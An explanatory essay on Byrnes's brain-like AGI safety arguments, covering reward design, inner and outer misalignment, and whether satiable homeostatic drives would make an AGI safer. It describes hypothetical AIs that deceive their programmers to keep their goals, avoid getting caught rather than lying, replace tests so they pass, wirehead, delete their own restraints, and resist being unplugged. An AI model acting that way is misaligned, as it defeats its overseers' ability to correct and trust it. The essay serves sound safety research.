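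When such a reward produces the wrong behavior, developers can switch the AI off, edit the reward and try again. For example, a program playing the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* scored points by driving its boat in circles while the boat was on fire, and its developers could have added rewards for passing waypoints along the course. In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of his series, Byrnes argues that this method will eventually fail. Suppose an AGI wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop to change its goal. A new goal would make a cure less likely, so the AGI prefers to trick the programmer. Staying in operation and gaining money and influence help with almost any long-term goal, a pattern that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence.

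There is strong evidence that category C is both appealing and flawed. Developers have recorded dozens of cases like the boat, including a program that learned to survive forever in Tetris by pausing the game. It is less certain that developers will neglect category B, because AI companies already work on making chatbots helpful and honest, though Byrnes doesn't expect their methods to work for a brain-like AGI. His prediction that editing will stop working is the hardest to test, because he expects editing to work well until an AGI is clever enough to deceive its developers.

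Byrnes also says that instrumental convergence applies only to agents that care about the distant future. Humans combine preferences about the distant future with others, such as wanting to act honestly now. An AGI with no long-term preferences would avoid the problem, but he thinks it would achieve little and that a less careful company would soon build a more ambitious one.

### Why a good reward is hard to write

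Even if the goal were better than a bank balance, the programmer would have to write it as code before the AGI had learned any concepts. The brainstem is similarly limited, since it can detect sugar but has no concept of debt or honesty. Byrnes says that if a team wrote a 700-page book about how an AGI should behave, nobody would know how to turn it into a reward function.

Researchers therefore look for things that a program can score. In a proposal called AI safety via debate, two copies of an AGI argue for different answers and the winner gets a point. The reward is indirect because nobody can write a reward for giving the right answer to a question unless they already know the answer.

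The difficulty is clearest with honesty. A programmer could reduce the reward whenever the AGI lies, but the code can only penalise lies that somebody detects. The code for penalising lying is therefore the same as the code for penalising getting caught. In *Reward Function Design*, a guide to his recent thinking, Byrnes argues that the AGI would learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying. Small undetected lies would often benefit it, so it would come to see secretly breaking rules as good in general.

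Greater intelligence would not solve this. The AGI would understand what the programmer meant but might not adopt it as a goal. Byrnes borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens tell humans that they created humanity and meant people to eat their own children. Humans would understand what the aliens intended and still refuse.

Rewards can also conflict with each other. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines designing a bird's brain that already has a circuit for judging songs. The obvious rule, giving more reward for better singing, would work badly when the bird has to choose between practising and looking for food, because a bad singer would get the least reward for practising even though it needs the most practice.

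### Outer and inner misalignment

Outer misalignment means that the reward function rewards behaviour the designer did not want. For example, an AI that gets points when its code passes a set of tests might replace the tests with a line that always reports success.

Inner misalignment means that the learned value function differs from the reward function, so the agent pursues something other than what the reward function rewards. The agent plans using its value function, while the reward function scores what has already happened. That score can correct the value function, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already carried out a plan to copy itself onto the internet.

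Byrnes's clearest example of inner misalignment is a person who avoids an addictive drug. Their reward function would score the drug highly, but their value function rates taking it as bad because they don't want to become addicted. Since they never try it, they never get the reward that might change their mind. Someone already addicted to alcohol may take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which edits their reward function to match their value function. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer who had written the reward function would find it hard to predict what such an agent would do.

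Eliminating inner misalignment would not make an AGI safe. A value function that predicted reward perfectly would very highly rate hacking the reward function to set it to the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. If the value function failed to predict this reward, it would by definition be inner misaligned.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that trained agents will probably not care mainly about reward. Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Someone who goes out for pizza thinks about friends and the way to the restaurant, and these thoughts grow stronger when the pizza tastes good. If a human presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin, the AI will come to care about rubbish. Once the AI understands the button, it has a reason not to press it, because pressing it would make the AI care about the button instead. In 2023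 Turner added that the post was about model-free methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour without giving it a model of the world to plan with.

A brain-like AGI would have such a model, but Byrnes accepts much of the argument, since the person who avoids the drug is turning down reward. He would say only that an agent won't necessarily seek reward. If finishing tasks always brought reward early in training, the agent might come to want finished tasks, or reward, or both. A critic in the same discussion replied that finishing tasks and getting reward seldom match exactly. If an AI can earn slightly more reward by working out what will impress its human judges, training will keep pushing it to do that. Turner gives good reason to doubt that wireheading is inevitable, but a designer still wouldn't know what the agent will want instead.

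The philosopher de Font Reaulx describes a related puzzle in 2026 lecture slides. Theorists expect reward to be simple enough to match an innate signal, but also to describe what an agent is ultimately trying to achieve.

Some readers object that no single reward score, however well designed, can survive strong optimisation. Byrnes largely agrees about the danger. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he argues that the process that fits an AGI's desires to its reward function will also fit them to the function's flaws. If the reward includes human feedback, the AGI might kidnap people's families to force them to give it good feedback.

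One possible remedy is to stop updating the AGI's desires at some point while it continues to learn facts. But its desires might then fail to keep up with its understanding. An AGI that wants to do what its owner wants may later learn that the owner's wants contradict each other, and it is unclear what it would do then. Byrnes has no general solution, but he thinks human compassion depends on stopping some updates in particular situations.

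### Social instincts as an existing example

Byrnes turns to social instincts because they are evidence that some reward functions can produce concern for others. He imagines being offered a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. He concludes from such cases that the human reward function responds to thoughts as well as behaviour. He calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, as in almost all reinforcement learning today. He believes that every behaviourist reward would eventually lead a capable AGI to deceive its makers.

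It is hard to see how a genome could build a reward that responds to thoughts. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that the genome can't directly detect when someone thinks about death, family or cheating on a partner, because it can't predict which neurons will represent these concepts, just as it can't for nutritious food. Even if the concept of a person usually formed in the same place, it wouldn't in people blind from birth, whose brains develop very different functional areas but who still care about other people. Turner put the chance that the genome can access several such concepts at about 3%.

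Byrnes proposes an indirect route, like the one he proposes for salt. The brainstem has innate detectors for faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. When they respond, they train a learned predictor to recognise signs that a person is present. When nobody is present, this training stops but the predictor keeps working, so it can react to the mere thought of someone suffering and trigger a real negative reward. Because the training has stopped, the brain does not learn to ignore people who are absent.

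Some critics of Turner pointed to imprinting, in which an innate circuit makes a chick follow a large moving thing nearby and so learn who its parent is. Turner replied that the chick can see its parent, whereas he knew of no signal that could reliably lead the brain to a concept such as being cheated. Byrnes's proposal plausibly answers this for compassion, since people have faces and voices, but it is less clear how it would work for fairness.

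In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers which human social drives a designer might copy. What he calls Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. By itself, it might lead an AGI to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He would therefore add Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to have the approval of people one likes or admires. Even imagining their approval brings some reward, and he thinks pride comes from this. An AGI might then take pride in being honest and respecting people's wishes. Byrnes would leave out the human enjoyment of enemies' suffering and the urge to pick fights.

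Byrnes worries that such an AGI might care about teddy bears, or fail to care about people. He is also unsure whether its honesty would last. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence might have no realistic chance of getting caught. He argues both sides in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that people can also be motivated by how they would look to a cartoon character, who could never catch them.

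The circuits behind these drives are mostly unknown, and Byrnes's account of them is a hypothesis he first sketched in 2024. Rodent studies do support the idea that social motives have innate sources. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability.

The closest parallel to hunger is loneliness. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Ding Liu and colleagues in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified two groups of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus. One becomes active when a mouse is isolated and drives it to seek company. The other becomes active at reunion and produces a kind of social satiety. The mice needed touch to satisfy this need. Byrnes accepts this as a second well-identified homeostatic circuit, after hunger's. The study is good evidence that a need for company can work much as hunger does, but a mouse can want company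 without caring how its companions feel.

In 2025 Byrnes called for a field of reward function design. He complained that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, while the rest covers how to maximise it. The few existing ideas include curiosity and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Byrnes wants researchers to find dozens more. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* similarly argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored what signals should drive learning.

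### Whether the argument applies to language models

Today's language models get their aims differently from a brain-like AGI, and Byrnes says conclusions about one don't simply carry over to the other. Language models first learn to imitate human text, which he believes gives them most of their abilities and helps them follow instructions sensibly. For example, a model asked to remove memory leaks from a program usually won't just delete all the code. But he also thinks imitation prevents language models from working things out far beyond what humans already know. In his view, a brain-like AGI would have neither this safety benefit nor this limit.

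One reader replied that training on text gives a model many possible behaviours and reinforcement learning then selects among them, so reward design already matters for language models. Byrnes accepts a version of this for future models, saying in *Reward Function Design* that his argument about deception would apply equally to language models if their competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

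In January 2026 Byrnes wrote that language models were not AGI and could not, for example, found a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He also warned against treating success on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, as a sign of superintelligence. By late 2026 language models were completing much longer tasks than a year before, in line with the rapid growth the evaluator METR has measured. But even a task that takes a skilled person a day or more is far short of running a company for years.

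## Whether drives that can be satisfied would make an AGI safer

A hungry person who has eaten enough stops wanting food, but a company's bank balance can always be higher. Several writers have therefore argued that an AI with drives like hunger would stop once it had met its needs, which would make it safer than one that tries to raise a score.

SlimeMoldTimeMold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025) argues in its part on artificial intelligence that drives that can be satisfied would make an AI safer. The bloggers give three reasons to fear an AI that maximises reward. The first is that designers usually specify the wrong goal. Someone who rewards a program for designing fast creatures, for example, may get very tall ones that reach high speeds by falling over. The second is that complex behaviour needs a complex reward function, which is hard to check. The third, and in their view the most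 serious, is that no amount of reward is enough for a maximiser.

They think animals work differently, by tracking a set of errors and trying to reduce each one to zero. A person on a beach in Tahiti with a drink in hand has few errors left to correct, and so does very little. An AI could work the same way. If the US Postal Service rewarded an AI for every package it delivered, the AI would pursue deliveries by any means and probably destroy humanity. If it tried to minimise delivery time instead, it might stage a coup to stop anyone sending packages, but it would then become inactive. Since even this safer version might overthrow the government, the proposal is about limiting the damage from a badly chosen goal. A reader doubted that it would limit the damage, because the AI might seize as much matter as it could to make sure nobody ever sent a package again.

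SlimeMoldTimeMold warn that drives like ours don't guarantee safety, since Hitler had the same kind of drives as everyone else. They also warn that a designer could accidentally build a runaway AI by making it control a rate of change instead of a level. For example, a greenhouse AI that had to double the number of plants every week would soon need the whole universe.

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher who has written about homeostatic goals for AI since 2017, proposes giving an AI several needs at once. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he suggests penalising the squared distance of each need from its target:

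U = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

Here xᵢ is the current level of a need, xᵢ* is its target and wᵢ is its importance. Suppose food and drink each have a target of 100 and a weight of 1. An agent with 150 units of food and 50 of drink has the same total as one with 100 of each, but its penalty is 5,000 and the balanced agent's is zero, so extra food can't make up for thirst. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli, Peng and colleagues, 2024) likewise described balancing several objectives as a basic skill of all animals that AI systems lacked.

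Pihlakas expects such an AI to be easier to control. If someone asked it for 100 paperclips, it would make about 100 and then sit idle. It would also expect people to change its targets from time to time, so it would have little reason to plan for the distant future or resist new instructions.

### Reward as a shrinking deficit

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave homeostatic reward a mathematical form in 2011. As Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, present their model, a drive D measures how far the body is from a set point, meaning a fixed target level. The reward is proportional to the fall in D:

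r = β(D before − D after)

The constant β only sets the scale, so it can be 1 here. Suppose an animal's energy level is H, its set point is 100, and D = (100 − H)². A meal adds 20 to H.

| Energy before meal | Energy after meal | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 95 | 115 | 25 | 225 | −200 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to one that is nearly full. This quantifies Byrnes's reply about the tenth donut, since one fixed rule can assign a high reward to the first donut and a negative reward to the tenth.

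The formula also removes the incentive to go hungry before a meal, which a simple bonus for eating would create. An animal that let its energy fall from 80 to 60 to enjoy a meal more would lose 1,200 in reward, and eating its way back to 80 would only recover that loss.

Adding up the rewards over time shows what an agent that plans ahead would do. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is:

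r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting deficit, D₀, so to maximise its total reward it has to keep every later deficit small, with the nearest ones counting most. An agent that is full today therefore still has a reason to think about next month's food.

### Set points and looser feedback

Byrnes agrees that the brain uses feedback to regulate the body, but he doubts that it works as neatly as the formula suggests. In *Re SMTM*, his reply to the bloggers, he says the circuit containing the hunger neurons provides feedback, but he answers "kinda, but not really" to the question of whether it has a set point, a comparator and an error signal. In July 2026 he added a pointer to earlier research on "settling points", which are levels at which opposing influences happen to balance. An example is the water level in a lake with one river flowing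 in and another flowing out. The level may stay steady even though nothing in the lake represents a target.

Byrnes also rejects the idea that all pleasure comes from correcting an error. A brownie sundae might plausibly correct a shortage of sugar and fat, but it makes less sense to say that a beautiful view corrects a shortage of beautiful views, or that heroin corrects a shortage of heroin. Someone could defend the theory by inventing a new deficit for each pleasure, but then it would explain nothing. He prefers to say that pleasure signals that something good is happening, and that meeting a bodily need is one important case of this.

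Despite these doubts, an engineer could still build a machine with clearly defined targets. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), for example, proposes giving an artificial agent a preferred range for each internal variable, such as energy, heat or strain on its motors. The ranges can have soft edges, so small deviations matter less than large ones.

SlimeMoldTimeMold argue that every known intelligence is a minimiser, so humans prove that a minimising AI is possible, while nobody has shown that an intelligent maximiser is. Doubts about whether all human motives are deficits weaken this argument. If people also act on other motives, humans don't prove that a general intelligence can run on deficits alone. Curiosity may be such a motive, and Byrnes thinks an AGI would need it. Pihlakas would treat curiosity as a need for novelty that a person can satisfy for a day but that returns the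 next.

### Benchmarks for bounded goals

Some of the work testing these ideas is connected to Byrnes's series. In 2022 three members of the effective altruism community in Hamburg answered his call for people to reverse-engineer human social instincts, and announced their work in *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"*. Pihlakas joined them in January 2023, according to the *aintelope project update*. He now also works with Three Laws, a research collective that wants AI designers to aim for a healthy equilibrium instead of endless maximisation.

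In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), Pihlakas tested whether AI agents can learn bounded goals. The agents moved around a small grid in search of food. In one task more food was always better, while in the homeostasis task they lost points for having too little or too much. A third task added a need for drink. He trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms for about a million steps each, then tested them on layouts they had not seen. He also tested GPT-4o mini, a small language model, and a program that followed hand-written rules. The November 2025 version of the paper gives these average scores:

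| Agent | Unlimited food | Food homeostasis | Food and drink homeostasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN, three versions | 19.86 to 19.88 | −91.56 to −90.68 | −184.37 to −182.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each available action, did almost perfectly when more food was always better, but on food homeostasis it did no better than an agent moving at random. The hand-written rules scored well on food homeostasis, so the task was possible. The other two learning algorithms also failed at homeostasis, but their failure is less informative because they had trouble even with unlimited food. When the layout stayed the same from training to testing, the best DQN score for food homeostasis rose only to −72.91.

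These results show that building a limit into a reward function doesn't guarantee that the agent will respect it. But the totals don't distinguish eating too much from eating too little, and GPT-4o mini had only one trial per task. More importantly, the benchmark measures whether agents can learn bounded goals, not whether agents that have learned them are safer.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and let language models choose how much to consume at each of 100 steps. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku had to keep a randomly fluctuating quantity near 100. Both mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often did well at first and then let one grow uncontrollably. In the most extreme trial, GPT-4o mini consumed more and more of one resource, up to 325 units in a single step, and finished 10,978 above the target.

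The researchers suggest several explanations, including that the models may have copied their own recent actions instead of checking the current state, or that training may have given them a habit of maximising. Both were small models from 2024, tested in only ten trials each, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The models also received their targets as instructions, whereas hunger is part of the reward function that shapes an animal's wants. Still, the runaway trials are a warning that an agent can start out acting as if it understands "enough" and later stop doing so.

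### Whether developers would use such drives

Byrnes rejects the claim that homeostatic AI would be safe. Some of his arguments would hold even if satiable drives worked perfectly, because they concern what people will choose to build. He says developers already make AIs that stop when a job is done, and he expects them to keep doing so. But people also want AIs that can earn a billion dollars through creative planning, and they will try to build those too.

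Competition makes this worse, because a company whose AI does a reasonable job and then stops may lose business to a competitor whose AI keeps working, even if that second AI might escape human control. These are strong reasons to doubt that satiable drives would make the world safe, but they aren't evidence that an AI with such drives would itself be dangerous. They would also be much weaker if governments could enforce a ban on AIs that never stop.

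Byrnes explains the difference between these AIs partly by contrasting two kinds of optimisation. One is like managing warehouse stock, where the aim is to avoid having too much or too little, and he puts the body's automatic reactions, such as sweating, in this group. The other, such as winning at chess or making a billion dollars, requires exploring very different strategies. But this contrast combines two questions, whether a goal has an end and whether reaching it takes creative planning. A chess player can stop after winning, and an AI could stop once it has made a billion dollars. A goal that can be satisfied may therefore still require the kind of planning that worries Byrnes.

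### Whether the drives would restrain an AGI

Byrnes's other arguments are about the drives themselves. The simplest is that minimising and maximising are mathematically the same, because maximising X means minimising −X, or 1/X if X is positive. This is correct, so calling an AI a "minimiser" doesn't make it safe. An AI that minimised one divided by the number of paperclips would never stop making them, because its error would shrink toward zero without reaching it. SlimeMoldTimeMold could reply that the agent needs a target it can reach. Byrnes recognises this distinction, and contrasts putting three paperclips in a bin with making as much money as possible, but he worries that developers who aim for the first sort of motivation may produce the second by accident. The grid results give some support to the view that bounded goals are hard to instil, although an agent can fail to learn a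 limit without acquiring an unbounded goal.

He also warns that an AI might remove its own restraint. He imagines a lazy AI that has to improve a solar cell, finds a decent design and stops. It could delete the part of its code that makes it lazy, or create a copy without that part, because this takes little effort and leads to slightly better solar cells. Byrnes compares it to a person who decides to take Adderall, a stimulant. This is a strong objection to relying on laziness, which limits the effort an agent puts into a goal it could always pursue further. It is a weaker objection to relying on satiation, because an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips gains nothing, by its own standards, from wanting more.

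An agent whose drives can be satisfied might still find an unrestrained helper useful until it reaches its target. Pihlakas plans a benchmark in which an agent can create either a runaway optimiser or another kind of helper, and has to learn to create only the second kind.

Hunger counts against the idea that a satisfied agent stays at rest. Byrnes notes that he has eaten about 40,000 meals and still wants another, and he uses this to argue that people shouldn't trust their sense of what would be absurd for an AI to want. It seems absurd that an AI would wipe out humanity to raise a solar cell's efficiency from 23% to 23.1%, but wanting a meal after 40,000 others might look absurd too. The comparison is loose, because hunger returns when the body runs low on energy again, while a solar cell design doesn't get used up.

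The example is a sound argument that satisfying a drive doesn't put an agent permanently at rest, and Pihlakas concedes that homeostatic goals can be limited at any moment yet unlimited over time. But Byrnes presumably ate no more at his latest meal than at earlier ones. Recurring needs can keep an agent active without making it demand more each time. The greater risk comes from an agent that foresees its future needs and tries to provide for all of them now.

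Byrnes shows how this could happen with the example of Joe, an ambitious startup founder with two young children. A mob boss credibly threatens to murder the children in exactly ten years. Joe would gather money to hire guards and make friends with the police chief and local officials. He would try to stay alive, learn new skills and avoid anything that might make him care less about the outcome, including LSD and Buddhist enlightenment. He has ordinary human drives and a goal he can meet, yet for ten years he would seek the same resources and self-protection that researchers fear an AGI would seek.

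SlimeMoldTimeMold had argued that instrumental convergence is not a problem for such agents. They observed that people, dogs, deer and squid don't spend their free time gathering power, and that people often watch television instead. But they allowed that an agent might seek power when it lacks the means to meet its needs, and Joe is in that position. The disagreement is about how often an AGI would be too. Most animals don't plan years ahead, but an AGI that did would almost always find some possible threat to its supplies, and the formula for total reward gives it a reason to prepare.

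Byrnes also thinks most people don't grab power because social and moral drives make them want to follow norms and fit in. A small experiment by Yoshida and Man illustrates that these drives can be separate from bodily needs. One simulated agent could either eat or pass food to a partner that had no other way to get it. Agents driven only by their own energy levels rarely shared, even when they could observe that the partner was hungry. They shared reliably only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to their own. This is unsurprising, since passing food did nothing for the giver's own energy, but it shows that an agent with limited needs can still be indifferent to the needs of others.

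Satiation may still help restrain people. Laziness, limited foresight and a lack of opportunity probably do too, and observing people watching television can't separate these causes. But Joe's case does show that a goal with an end can require a great deal of power along the way. Pihlakas's suggestion that an AI should avoid planning far ahead would address this more directly than satiation does, though such an AI, like any AGI without long-term preferences, would achieve less.

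### A drive to recharge

When a reader asked Byrnes whether AI agents could benefit from homeostatic drives, he replied that he was "a bit skeptical". His example was a robot with an innate desire to recharge when its battery runs low. He wrote that robots will eventually be dangerously powerful, and that he doesn't want them to have any innate motivation beyond doing what their supervisor wants, acting ethically, or whatever better goal people come up with. A robot with such a goal could still want to recharge in order to achieve it.

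An innate drive to recharge could conflict with a capable AGI's motive to follow instructions, which is a good reason not to add the drive. If a supervisor told it to let its battery run down, a robot that valued charging only as a means to other goals would have no reason left to charge, but a robot with an innate drive would still want to.

However, the danger would remain without the drive. A robot that badly wanted to finish a task would also want to keep its battery charged, and might resist anyone who tried to unplug it. Byrnes's answer depends on first giving the robot a goal that makes it accept being unplugged, and he says nobody yet knows how to write one.

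His reason also applies less well to a robot that is still learning and doesn't yet know what happens when its battery runs out. But even this robot may not need a drive. In Byrnes's account of the brain, a homeostatic circuit can trigger rewards and also automatic reactions, such as goosebumps. A programmer could similarly write a fixed routine that sends the robot to its charger when the battery is low, and leave charging out of the reward function.
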